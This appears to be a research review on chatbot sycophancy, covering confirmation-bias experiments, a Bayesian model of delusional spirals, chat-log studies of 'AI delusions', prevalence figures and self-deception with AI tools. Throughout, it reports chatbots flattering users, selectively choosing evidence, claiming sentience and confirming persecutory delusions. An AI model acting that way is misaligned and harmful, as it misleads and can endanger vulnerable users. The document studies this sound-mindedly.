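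Here the rule was that all three numbers must be even. The 557 participants saw 2-4-6 and then two more sequences supplied by a chatbot based on GPT-5.1. After each sequence, they guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned them to different versions of the chatbot. If someone guessed "increases by 2", the confirming version might show 8-10-12 and the disconfirming version 2-8-14.

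| Sequences the chatbot showed | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| Chosen to contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Chosen to fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Default chatbot, no instructions on sequences | 5.9% | +5.4 |

People with the default chatbot found the rule only a fifth as often as those who saw random even numbers. Their confidence rose by 5.4 points, so the chatbot mostly preserved confidence that a fair sample would have taken away. About seven in ten people who saw random numbers still got the rule wrong, but most of them had lost confidence in their guess.

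Another version praised participants enthusiastically but had no instructions about which sequences to show. Of those who used it, 11.8% found the rule, so there is no sign that praise made the chatbot more harmful than the default version. As in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, the choice of evidence seems to have mattered most.

Some of the comparisons are weak. The difference in discovery between the confirming and disconfirming versions (8.4% and 14.1%) could easily be due to chance, although the researchers had predicted it. Contradicting someone's guess may not help much if the contradicting example suggests another wrong rule, as 2-8-14 might, since it still goes up in equal steps. People did worse with the default chatbot than with the disconfirming one, but the difference was only just statistically significant, and only on a one-sided test.

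Dropout rates also differed between the groups. Among people who saw random numbers, 16.1% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% of those with the confirming chatbot. The people who dropped out may have been the most confused, but this can't explain the main result. Even if a sixth of the random group had dropped out and all of them would have failed, the group's discovery rate would still have been about 25%.

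The default chatbot also may not have been tailoring its examples to each participant. Many people probably guessed that the numbers went up by two, and a chatbot that showed everyone an obvious sequence such as 8-10-12 would have produced much the same results without any sycophancy. The task was a five-minute game that paid $1.10, so participants had little reason to care whether their rule was right. People often care a great deal about their politics or their quarrels, which could make them harder to persuade or more eager to accept agreement.

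### When the chatbot also gives the other side

The mathematical model describes a chatbot whose examples all come from the user's hypothesis. Real chatbots usually mention some points against it, and this may matter more than their overall slant. Conlon and Schwardmann tested the effect on 30 kinds of decision, such as how much money to put into shares or how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Each of the 1,510 participants considered ten of these decisions and said which way they were leaning. Random assignment determined whether they then decided alone or first talked for about three minutes with either an ordinary chatbot or one told to help them feel confident in their leaning. The chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2.

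The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. On average, 62% of the considerations it raised supported the person's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet talking to it brought the decisions of people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations. Of 249 researchers whom Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed, 82% had predicted that it would push them further apart. The convergence was weaker with the more flattering chatbot, but even that chatbot didn't push people detectably further apart than if they had decided alone.

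On tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations. Decisions moving closer together wouldn't show this improvement by itself, since everyone might be moving towards the same mistake. People also became more confident, so the experiment doesn't rule out that some grew surer of wrong answers. But it shows that a measurably sycophantic chatbot can leave people better informed on average.

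Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect chatbots to agree with them and so give that agreement less weight. Someone who knows that a friend praises every plan pays attention when the friend hesitates. If they are right, flattery misleads people only when there is more of it than they expect. Consistent with this, people who used AI at least weekly moved further from their initial leanings than people who used it less. But frequent and occasional users differ in other ways, and Rathje and colleagues' participants saw flattering chatbots as unbiased, so they don't seem to have been allowing for flattery.

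The type of decision may explain part of the disagreement between these studies. Few people are strongly attached to a particular way of dividing a budget, and a chatbot can give them useful information about it. In a quarrel, the chatbot has only the user's account, so it can add much less.

Naveed and Fain also found little effect on opinions. They had 200 people discuss content moderation, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics with one of their four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. People changed their opinion ratings in about 37% of discussions, with no significant difference between versions. Their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale, again with no clear difference between versions.

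The experiment provided weak evidence that accuracy-focused replies can introduce doubt. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with the accuracy-focused version, compared with 3.6% with the ordinary one. But the two flattering versions fell in between, at 7.0% and 9.7%, when they should have had the lowest rates if flattery protects confidence. The overall difference was also no longer significant after a correction for the number of tests. With only about 50 people per version, the experiment could have missed moderate effects. Another 198 people used the chatbots for feedback on emails they had written, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ detectably between versions.

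### Do people want to be flattered?

Most people prefer a chatbot that agrees with them to one that challenges them. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, and approval made them about 13% more willing to use the source again. When Ibrahim and colleagues had 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging chatbots, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice, so at least some of them seem to have chosen it for company rather than guidance.

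The preference for agreement has limits. Naveed and Fain's participants rated the accuracy-focused version as less respectful than the others (3.66 out of 5, compared with 4.47 for the most sycophantic), and trusted it less than the ordinary one. But they didn't like either flattering version significantly more than the ordinary one, which was already quite agreeable. The accuracy-focused version's tone may also have lowered its ratings, since the instructions changed tone and agreement together. Conlon and Schwardmann found that people rated extra flattery as less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use the same chatbot again.

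Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy because users reward it. The other studies suggest that developers may also have little incentive to increase it. Commercial pressure could therefore keep chatbots about as sycophantic as they are now.

Over time, this preference could affect whom people ask for advice. By the end of Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week study, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to close friends and family. They spent no less time with other people than the neutral group did, but they were slightly less satisfied with that time (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). In another of the experiments, people who had discussed a problem with a sycophantic chatbot were more likely to feel that they had talked it through enough (d = 0.26). If they don't mention it to a friend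 as well, they lose a chance to be corrected.

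## Can long conversations with an agreeable chatbot lead to delusion?

In early 2025, an accountant named Eugene Torres began using a chatbot for office tasks. He had no history of mental illness, but within weeks he believed that he was trapped in a false universe and had to unplug his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. He survived. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues cite his case in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) as an example of a delusional spiral, in which someone grows more and more confident in a false belief during a long conversation with a chatbot that keeps affirming it.

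Long conversations with an agreeable chatbot probably make some people's delusions worse, especially if symptoms have already begun. Nobody has shown how often these conversations cause delusions in people who would otherwise have stayed well.

Journalists often call these cases "AI psychosis". In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) prefer "AI delusions" because psychosis is a broader condition that can also include disorganised thought and hallucinations, such as hearing voices. In psychiatry, a delusion is a belief that stays fixed despite contrary evidence.

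### How flattery could mislead a rational person

Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model to test whether flattery could produce a spiral without any illness or wishful thinking on the user's part. It resembles the model by Batista and Griffiths, but here the user states her opinion afresh in every round, so each reply can affect the next one. A round has four steps:

1. The user states an opinion on a yes-or-no question, such as whether vaccines are safe. If she is 70% sure that they are, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
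2. The bot looks privately at two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the true answer and a 40% chance of pointing to the false one.
3. The bot reports one piece. An impartial bot picks at random and reports it truthfully. A sycophantic bot reports whatever best supports the opinion the user has just stated, and may invent it.
4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, and the cycle repeats.

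Suppose that vaccines are in fact safe and that the user starts out undecided. Evidence of danger turns up 60% of the time if vaccines are dangerous and 40% of the time if they are safe. Each report of danger therefore multiplies the odds that they are dangerous by 0.6 ÷ 0.4 = 1.5, and each report of safety divides them by 1.5. After *n* more reports of danger than of safety, odds of 1 to 1 have become

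1.5ⁿ to 1.

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user becomes at least 99% sure of the falsehood within 100 rounds. To reach that threshold, she needs 12 more reports of danger than of safety, which bring the odds to about 130 to 1, or 99.2%. Eleven extra reports bring the odds to only about 86 to 1, or 98.9%.

This can happen by bad luck with an impartial bot, but it rarely does. Such a bot reports danger 40% of the time, so the chance that its reports of danger will ever outnumber its other reports by 12 is (0.4 ÷ 0.6)¹², or about 0.8%.

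A bot that never lies can do more damage by choosing which truth to mention. For example, a bot might have two pieces of evidence about vaccines, each with an independent 60% chance of pointing to safety. If the user says that vaccines are dangerous, the bot can support her unless both pieces point to safety, which happens 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time. She therefore hears a report of danger 64% of the time, instead of the 40% she would if the bot picked a piece at random. If she says that vaccines are safe, she hears a report of danger only when both pieces point to danger, which happens 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time.

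An undecided user states each view equally often, so she hears about danger 40% of the time on average, exactly as she would from an impartial bot. The trouble starts if a few early reports happen to tip her towards danger, because she then voices that view more often. When her belief in danger is *p*, the share of reports that support it is

0.64*p* + 0.16(1 − *p*) = 0.16 + 0.48*p*.

This passes 50% once *p* reaches about 71%. Three extra reports of danger take her from 50% to 77%, and from then on, the bot's true statements push her further from the truth on average. With these values, if the bot flattered in every reply and users thought it was impartial, about 15% of them would eventually become 99% sure of the falsehood.

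### When the user knows about the flattery

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations at each of 11 levels of sycophancy, from a bot that never flatters to one that always does. They also varied whether the bot could lie and what the simulated user knew about it. Naive users assumed the bot was impartial, while informed users knew it might flatter them and tried to work out how often from its replies.

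| | Bot can lie | Bot reports only true evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | Spirals increase with sycophancy, reaching 50% of conversations when the bot always flatters | Fewer spirals, but they still increase with sycophancy |
| Informed user | Far fewer spirals; more than with an impartial bot when 10% to 50% of replies are sycophantic, with a decline from 60% upwards | More spirals than with a lying bot; more than with an impartial bot once 20% of replies are sycophantic |

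A bot that invented claims at random also caused spirals in naive users, but fewer than the flattering bot did at the same rate of misbehaviour. Random lies don't depend on what the user has just said, so expressing a mistaken belief doesn't make the bot more likely to support it.

Informed users protect themselves best against a bot that flatters constantly, because they can easily detect the flattery. An impartial bot would agree with a user ten times in a row at most 0.6% of the time, even if she were right every time. A user who sees constant agreement therefore soon concludes that the bot's reports are worthless, and her confidence stays near 50%.

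A moderately sycophantic bot is harder to detect. If it flatters in 30% of its replies and is impartial in the rest, it agrees with a false opinion 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 58% of the time. An impartial bot agrees with a true opinion 60% of the time, so a user who is wrong and mildly flattered meets almost as much agreement as one who is right and hears fair evidence. The truthful bot's 64% is just as hard to tell apart from 60%, even when it flatters in every reply. The user could learn more by voicing the opposite opinion and seeing whether the bot agreed with that too, but she does this less often as she becomes more certain.

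Still, Bayes' rule keeps the informed user's risk small. If she starts at 50% and her assumptions about the bot are right on average, she has at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of a falsehood. That limit applies to the average across all levels of sycophancy, so the risk at one level can be higher. The naive user has no such protection because she reasons perfectly from a mistaken assumption about the bot, so the "ideal Bayesians" of the paper's title are in serious danger mainly when they misunderstand the bot.

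Chandra and colleagues reply that small risks matter at this scale, and quote OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, who wrote that 0.1% of a billion users is still a million people. They also point out that Torres and another user, Allan Brooks, continued to spiral even after they began to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them. Brooks had come to believe that he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery with a chatbot's help. Real users may respond to a warning quite differently from simulated users, and experiments would need to test this.

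### What the model leaves out

The model shows how someone can go from 50% sure of a belief to nearly certain, but few people start out 50% sure that they live in a false universe. Someone who gave a belief 1 chance in 1,000 would need 29 more supporting reports than opposing ones to become over 99% sure of it. At first, she would also voice the belief in only about 1 of every 1,000 rounds, so a flattering bot would usually support the opposite view. Real spirals may avoid this obstacle by starting with a more plausible belief and moving in steps to less plausible ones, but the model can't show this because it covers only one fixed question.

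The simulated user also gives up a false belief as easily as she adopts it. Twelve opposing reports would take her from 99% confidence back to about 50%, whereas a delusion, by definition, resists contrary evidence. She cannot consult friends or check a report herself, and she doesn't lose sleep, take drugs or grow fond of the chatbot. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only belief, while people in these episodes often spend excessive time with a chatbot and withdraw from others.

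The bot is simplified too, in that it responds to the user's latest opinion and has no memory of what it told her before. Records of real spirals suggest that this omission is important.

### Nineteen people's chat logs

Moore and colleagues collected chat logs from 19 people, one of whom had died by suicide, who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. Some of the logs came through a survey that the researchers advertised between September 2025 and January 2026, and others through the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that AI has harmed them. Journalists had already reported on some of the cases and corroborated events in the logs.

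The logs held 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was mostly GPT-4o. About half of the participants had developed pseudoscientific theories, such as one about faster-than-light travel, and about half had discussed AI sentience at length. All the participants treated the chatbot as sentient at some point. One participant began by using the chatbot to write fiction and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

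The researchers read samples of every log and drew up 28 codes to describe the messages, such as "user endorses a delusion" and "chatbot claims to be sentient". They then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each code fitted each message, given the three messages before it. On 560 messages that people had also coded, Gemini matched the human majority 77.9% of the time. The human coders also often disagreed with one another, so the percentages are approximate.

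The chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5% of their messages. One told a user that an idea was the kind that "becomes multi-billion-dollar IP". In 21.2% of messages, the chatbots implied or claimed that they had feelings or consciousness. The figure for grand significance is better evidence of flattery than Moore and colleagues' broader finding that well over two-thirds of chatbot messages showed some form of sycophancy. Their definition of sycophancy includes summarising what the user has just said, which any good listener does and which accounted for 36.3% of messages.

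Affection also seems to have contributed. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within its next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Conversations also continued for more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people already attached to it may have talked longer and drawn more affection from it.

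The study by Moore and colleagues has no comparison group of users who stayed well, so it can't show whether 37.5% is unusual. Cheng and colleagues found that ordinary chatbots also take their users' side more than other people do. Moore and colleagues left out logs that contained no sign of delusion, so their study describes these spirals but can't show who is at risk of one.

Many of these conversations were with models that are now old. But *DelusionEval* (2026), a test that uses real transcripts from 18 people who reported spirals, found that newer chatbots still behave in ways typical of these conversations.

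### Does the chatbot lead or follow?

If a chatbot only echoed a user's delusions, it would look sycophantic in a log even though it hadn't changed what the user believed. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) used logs from 19 people to look for influence both from user to chatbot and from chatbot to user. By their count, 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots' messages endorsed a delusion.

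They assumed that each delusional message raises the odds of another, and that this effect fades over the following turns. They then estimated the size and duration of the effect for each pair of speakers.

| Influence | Turns until half the effect of a message has gone | Average accumulated effect on the odds of a delusional message |
|---|---|---|
| User on chatbot | 0.5 | × 1.3 |
| Chatbot on user | 0.8 | × 1.5 |
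| User on own later messages | 2.4 | × 1.5 |
| Chatbot on own later messages | 2.5 | × 3.0 |

A user's delusional message had by far the strongest immediate effect, but it wore off almost at once. The chatbot's influence on itself was the largest over a whole conversation. This makes sense because an LLM writes each reply as a continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier endorsements. A chatbot could therefore keep a delusion going after the user had stopped pushing it, which the bot in Chandra and colleagues' model cannot do.

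Mehta and colleagues' statistical model fitted the chat logs significantly worse when they removed the chatbot's influence on the user. This means that what the chatbot had said helped predict whether the user's next message would be delusional, even after accounting for the user's own earlier messages. Statisticians call this Granger causality, but despite the name, it shows only that one thing helps predict another. If a user and a chatbot spend an hour on a theory of cosmic consciousness, each one's messages will help predict the other's simply because they share a topic.

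### How common are these cases?

Researchers have looked for such cases in hospital records and in chatbot companies' data. Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026) reports a study of everyone who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. For *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use*, Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard searched the psychiatric records of one Danish region for the words "chatbot" and "ChatGPT".

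OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how many users show signs of a mental health emergency. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and other researchers from Anthropic and academia used Claude to classify 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

| Source | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric News | Patients with psychosis linked to chatbot use | 28 of 215,712 (0.013%) |
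| Olsen and colleagues | Patients whose notes suggest that a chatbot harmed their mental health in any way | 38 of nearly 54,000 (0.07%) |
| OpenAI | Weekly ChatGPT users with possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations in which Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied fabricated information | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |

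Three of these figures are close to 0.07%, but this is a coincidence, because one is a percentage of patients, one of users and one of conversations. None of them measures the share of chatbot users who become delusional because of a chatbot.

The hospital figures probably miss many cases, because a case appears in the records only if the patient mentioned the chatbot and a clinician wrote it down. In Aarhus University's *New research*, Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, calls its 38 patients the tip of the iceberg. But not all 38 had delusions. According to PsyPost's *AI and mental health*, chatbots appeared to have worsened delusions in 11, or about 0.02% of all patients studied, which is close to the Vanderbilt figure. Both studies cover people who were already receiving mental health care, so the rate in the general population could be very different.

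OpenAI's estimate of 0.07% includes everyone who showed possible signs of psychosis or mania in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT had anything to do with it. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at about that time, so this would be roughly 560,000 people a week. Many may have been false alarms. Suppose 10 users in every 100,000 really are in such a state, and a detector catches nine of them but also flags 0.06% of everyone else. It would flag 69 people, or 0.07%, and 60 of them would be false alarms. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI gives the same warning about rare conditions, and says its estimates may change materially as its methods improve.

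Anthropic's figures come closest to measuring what a chatbot does to beliefs. Sharma and colleagues looked for signs in the conversation that a user had accepted a distorted view of reality, such as acting on a conspiracy theory the AI had validated. They found such signs in 0.048% of conversations, which they consider a likely lower bound because people who act on a false belief often don't come back to tell the chatbot. But the classification was fairly loose. In their validation test, over 95% of Claude's ratings fell within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, so many "moderate" cases could have been rated "severe". The study also counts conversations rather than people, and one person in a delusional spiral may have hundreds of conversations.

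The conversations themselves support part of Chandra and colleagues' account. Claude most often risked distorting users' view of reality by validating what they already believed, and less often by inventing facts. In one group of conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that people were persecuting the user, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "100% certain". Most groups of such conversations escalated, with users seeking more validation and building on each answer. Users also gave conversations with a moderate or severe risk of distortion more thumbs-up ratings than average, so training on approval could reward these replies.

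### Did the chatbot cause the delusion?

The best-known cases reached researchers through newspapers and a support group, both of which select for severe harm that people blame on a chatbot. By late 2025, the Human Line Project had documented nearly 300 cases, fewer than would occur by coincidence alone. If only 1 person in 10,000 had a first psychotic episode each year for unrelated reasons, that would include 80,000 of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users. Many of them would probably discuss their new beliefs with it, and their chat logs could look much like the ones Moore and colleagues studied.

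To show that chatbots cause additional cases of delusion, researchers would have to compare the rate among chatbot users with the rate among similar people who don't use them. Nobody has good figures for either rate. In Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), psychiatrist John Torous says that the wave of patients some expected has not come. That is evidence against a very large effect, but a hospital could easily miss a small one.

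Many patients were also ill before they became absorbed in a chatbot. *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old man who believed that online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. He had already been diagnosed with psychosis and started medication when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI chatbot. The chatbot did not start his illness, though it may have affected him afterwards.

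This order of events was typical in the Vanderbilt study. In 64% of its 28 cases, the chatbot worsened existing symptoms, and in another 21% it was the subject of the delusion. It rarely set off new symptoms. Although 61% of the patients were in their first episode of psychosis, they could already have had symptoms, because a first episode often develops gradually and people can have symptoms for some time before they receive care. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, suggests that people at this stage are especially vulnerable because they are looking for an explanation of what is happening to them.

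A few cases are harder to explain by earlier illness. Torres reportedly had no psychiatric history. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a 26-year-old woman with no previous psychosis or mania who became psychotic while using a chatbot. But the paper mentions other risk factors, and leaves open whether the chatbot brought on a new illness or made an emerging one worse. Torous says that a chatbot certainly could trigger psychosis in someone with no history of it, but that this is very hard to prove, especially from media reports.

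People have also long formed delusions about the technology of their day. A 1919 paper described patients with schizophrenia who believed that an "influencing machine" was controlling them, sometimes through invisible wires. Carlbring and Andersson (2025), in *AI psychosis is not a new threat*, point out that later patients found personal messages in radio and television broadcasts. Few people would say that radio caused those illnesses, and ChatGPT may likewise be the subject of a delusion without being its cause.

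The Vanderbilt records suggest that this is true of some patients but not all. In 28 patients, psychosis was linked to using a chatbot. Another 28 had delusions about AI but showed no sign of having used generative AI, and for them AI seems to have played the role that radio once did. The chatbot users were about twice as likely to be in their first episode (61% compared with 29%), but these percentages are imprecise because each group had only 28 people. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can tell a user that he is right, and Carlbring and Andersson accept that a fluent program that answers back can seem more authoritative or personal than earlier media.

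Of the 28 cases, 24 (86%) came after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a notably sycophantic model, in May 2024, though that period covers only a little over half of the study. This timing may suggest that sycophancy contributed, but far more people were using chatbots by then, and clinicians had begun to hear about AI psychosis and may have asked about it more often.

Researchers could in principle settle the question by randomly assigning vulnerable people to months of conversation with a sycophantic or a neutral chatbot and seeing who became delusional, but this would be unethical. Short experiments on ordinary opinions show that flattery or selective evidence can preserve or increase people's confidence in what they already believe. This makes a similar effect on delusions plausible but does not demonstrate it. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that delusion-related language can increase over extended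 conversations with an AI, and that giving the AI a running score of such language reduced or reversed the increase. This is evidence that the chatbot's behaviour affects the course of a conversation, but language is only an indirect sign of belief.

It is also unclear what would have happened if the chatbot had disagreed. Mehta and colleagues note that contradicting a delusion often fails to change it, so someone with a less agreeable chatbot might have kept the belief or looked for agreement elsewhere.

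*The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use LLMs, concludes that the evidence can't establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. Østergaard also says that causation is hard to prove, but argues that doctors already know enough to advise caution for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. These positions are compatible because a doctor doesn't need proof of causation to advise a patient with delusions against spending hours with a chatbot that tends to confirm them. The patient gives up little by following the advice, and the possible harm is severe. The same evidence is much too weak to estimate how likely a chatbot is to make the average user delusional.

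Better evidence may come from a planned study, described in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*, in which researchers at UCSF and Stanford will compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The comparison could show whether symptoms appeared before or after heavy chatbot use, which neither set of records can reliably show alone.

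## How do people deceive themselves with generative tools?

People who work with generative tools overrate the results, phrase questions in ways that favour what they already think, and pick up opinions from text they helped to write. Most of these errors are probably honest. Self-deception in the strict sense requires a wish to believe something, and few experiments have tested for that wish.

Unlike the simulated users in the models of flattery and delusional spirals, real users have wishes. They also decide what to ask, which replies to reread and when to stop.

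### Does self-deception need an intention?

Suppose twelve publishers have rejected a man's novel. He asks a chatbot to list the novel's strengths, rereads the list several times, and wrongly concludes that the novel is brilliant.

A liar believes one thing and tries to make someone else believe another. If self-deception works the same way, the novelist must believe that his book is bad and try to make himself believe that it is good. This is puzzling because he would have to hold both beliefs at once and fall for a trick he knew about. The philosopher Donald Davidson nevertheless argued that self-deception involves an intention of this kind. On his account, the novelist thinks the evidence is against his book, finds this painful, and tries to change his own mind, for example by asking only about the book's strengths. He can hold both beliefs because they are kept apart in his mind.

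Alfred Mele, another philosopher, argued that a motive is enough for self-deception. On his account, a person is self-deceived if what he wants biases how he handles the evidence, this bias leads him to a false belief, and the evidence he has points the other way. The novelist may simply find the list more pleasant to reread than the rejection letters. He needs no plan to deceive himself, and he may never have believed that the book was bad.

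Davidson's defenders reply that wishes alone explain too little. Plenty of people want to be rich without coming to believe that they are, so something must determine which wishes turn into beliefs, and an intention could do that. Mele answers that people ask for less evidence before accepting a belief if wrongly rejecting it would hurt them more than wrongly accepting it. Giving up on a good novel would be a terrible loss to the novelist, while someone who wrongly thinks he is rich soon runs out of money.

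Experiments can rarely detect an intention to deceive oneself. But such an intention requires a motive, so a finding that shows no sign of a motive meets neither Davidson's test for self-deception nor Mele's. It may instead reflect honest misattribution (crediting the wrong source for a result or an idea) or biased search (looking for evidence in a way that mostly turns up one side). Either can leave people with a false belief they had no particular wish to hold.

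### Cheating and feeling clever

The best evidence of motivated belief about one's own ability comes from experiments that didn't use a chatbot. Penn State's *Fool yourself* describes four experiments, published in 2025, in which Sara Dommer, a marketing researcher at the university, gave people chances to cheat when the only reward was feeling smarter or healthier.

In one experiment, 195 people took a ten-question IQ test. Some saw the correct answers highlighted, supposedly so that they could track their progress, and reported higher scores than people who had to estimate theirs without the answers. Everyone then predicted their score on a second test that offered no way to cheat, and the people who had seen the answers overestimated how well they would do. In another experiment, people unscrambled words, such as "utmost" from "motuts". Those who saw the answer after three minutes claimed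 to have solved more words, gave more of the credit to their own intelligence, and were more likely to consider the task a fair test of intelligence.

Dommer calls this "diagnostic self-deception" because people cheat and then treat the result as a sign of their ability. The predictions are important evidence, since someone who knew he had cheated should expect to do worse without the answers. But hindsight bias could also explain them. Correct answers often look obvious once a person has seen them, so he may honestly think he would have chosen them anyway. This happens even with questions nobody cares about, so it doesn't depend on a wish to feel clever. Some people may also have predicted a high score to stay consistent with the one they had just claimed.

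The last experiment bears more directly on motive. Before a financial literacy test, about half of the 231 participants read that most American adults cannot pass a basic one. They cheated less than the others, which Dommer attributes to a stronger interest in learning how much they knew. If she is right, the cheating depended on what people wanted. But the statement may have made high scores seem less plausible, and so less tempting to claim. Dommer's participants meet Mele's definition better than any chatbot users in the studies below, though her experiments don't fully separate wishful thinking from hindsight.

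### Overrating work done with ChatGPT

A chatbot also supplies answers, but the user has to ask for them, which makes their source harder to forget. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the Law School Admission Test. Participants had ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, on the same screen and had to consult it at least once per problem. Before and after the test, they estimated how many problems they would solve with ChatGPT's help, how many they would solve alone, and how many ChatGPT would solve alone.

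| Problems solved, out of 20 | Estimate before | Estimate after | Actual average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant with ChatGPT | 16.0 | 16.5 | 13.0 |
| ChatGPT alone | 16.5 | 17.7 | 13.7 |
| Participant alone | 11.6 | 11.6 | 9.5 (other people, in an earlier study) |

People overestimated their joint score by about 3.5 points, but most of this error existed before they saw the first problem. They also expected ChatGPT to solve about three more problems than it did. The simplest explanation is that they thought ChatGPT was better at logic than it was. They probably also overestimated how well they could do alone, but that estimate didn't rise after they used ChatGPT, so there is no sign that they took its answers as proof of their own intelligence.

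They also had little evidence that would have corrected them. They had to estimate their scores without seeing them, and their confidence was only slightly higher for right answers (82.5 out of 100) than for wrong ones (77.0). This looks like overtrust in a tool. It doesn't meet Mele's test for self-deception, because nothing suggests that a wish caused it or that the evidence people had contradicted it.

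*Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) reports that the published version of the research added a second study, with 452 people. Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance* reports that the researchers promised participants extra pay for judging their own performance accurately. The participants still overestimated it, so they were probably not just boasting.

Koch argues that AI separates the quality of people's output from their understanding, and that people judge themselves by the output. This may happen over months of writing polished reports with AI. But it seems not to have happened in Fernandes and colleagues' first study, where participants' estimates of their unaided ability did not change. They had to consult ChatGPT on every problem, so they could hardly overlook its contribution.

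Koch and Aalto University both emphasise that AI use removed the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which the least skilled people overrate themselves the most. In the first study, the lowest scorers did overestimate the most, by 4.5 points on average, compared with 1.7 for the highest scorers. But people's estimates correlated only loosely with their scores (0.32), which tends to make whoever happens to score low look the most overconfident. Fernandes and colleagues used a statistical model that separated general overconfidence from poorer insight among weaker participants, and found only general overconfidence.

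AI literacy is less closely linked to overconfidence than the headlines suggest. Robin Welsch, one of the researchers, says in Aalto University's account that higher AI literacy brings more overconfidence. In the first study, people who reported more technical understanding of AI overestimated their scores more, but the correlation was 0.21, which accounts for only about 4% of the variation. Two other parts of the questionnaire, on critical appraisal and practical use of AI, had no clear link with overestimation. Participants also rated their own knowledge of AI, so the questionnaire may partly have identified people who rate themselves generously on everything. Nobody in the study received training, so the correlation doesn't show that AI literacy courses make people more overconfident.

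The event-planning experiments by Colombatto and colleagues give another reason to doubt that AI help inflates people's view of themselves. When people could choose whether to get advice, those who took it gained confidence mainly in the AI, while those who declined it gained confidence in themselves. In the second experiment, the researchers assigned advice at random, and the rise in self-confidence described earlier was slight. On average, people who received advice were no surer of their own planning afterwards than people who did not. Advice made those who had started out unsure a little more confident, and those who had started out confident a little less so.

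The advice also had no detectable effect on later tasks. Everyone planned the last event alone, and the two groups were about equally confident in themselves beforehand. People in this experiment didn't come to think of themselves as better planners in general, though four events in one sitting can't show what years of use might do.

### Asking for one side

Someone who wants the truth can still get one-sided evidence by asking a one-sided question. Leung and Urminsky (2025) investigated this in 21 studies with 9,906 people, reported in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*.

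First, they tested whether people's beliefs affect their search terms. They asked 713 people to name a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, say what they currently believed, and write a search term. The healthier people thought the food or drink was, the more their search terms tended to focus on benefits rather than risks (a correlation of 0.34). Only 8% said they had chosen their term to confirm what they believed, and excluding them barely changed the result.

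To test whether search terms affect beliefs, the researchers then randomly assigned 1,658 people to search Google for opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad". On all six topics, people's opinions afterwards leaned towards the phrase they had searched for, with effects ranging from 0.29 standard deviations for crime rates to 1.39 for nuclear energy. The phrase itself wasn't responsible, because when another group saw identical balanced results under different search terms for caffeine, their beliefs didn't differ.

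A chatbot can have the same effect. Leung and Urminsky showed 774 people ChatGPT's replies to opposite questions about caffeine, petrol prices, crime or nuclear energy, using the now old GPT-3.5. Although the replies mentioned the other side, they shifted opinions towards the question's slant, by about half a standard deviation on the last three topics. This resembles Batista and Griffiths' number puzzle, where people saw only examples that fitted their guess, but here the slant comes from the user's wording, and a chatbot can pass it on just by answering the question.

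These effects come from comparing two opposite searches, so they overstate how much ordinary searching entrenches beliefs. When people wrote their own search terms for six assigned topics, between 9% and 34% of the terms leaned to one side, and the rest were neutral.

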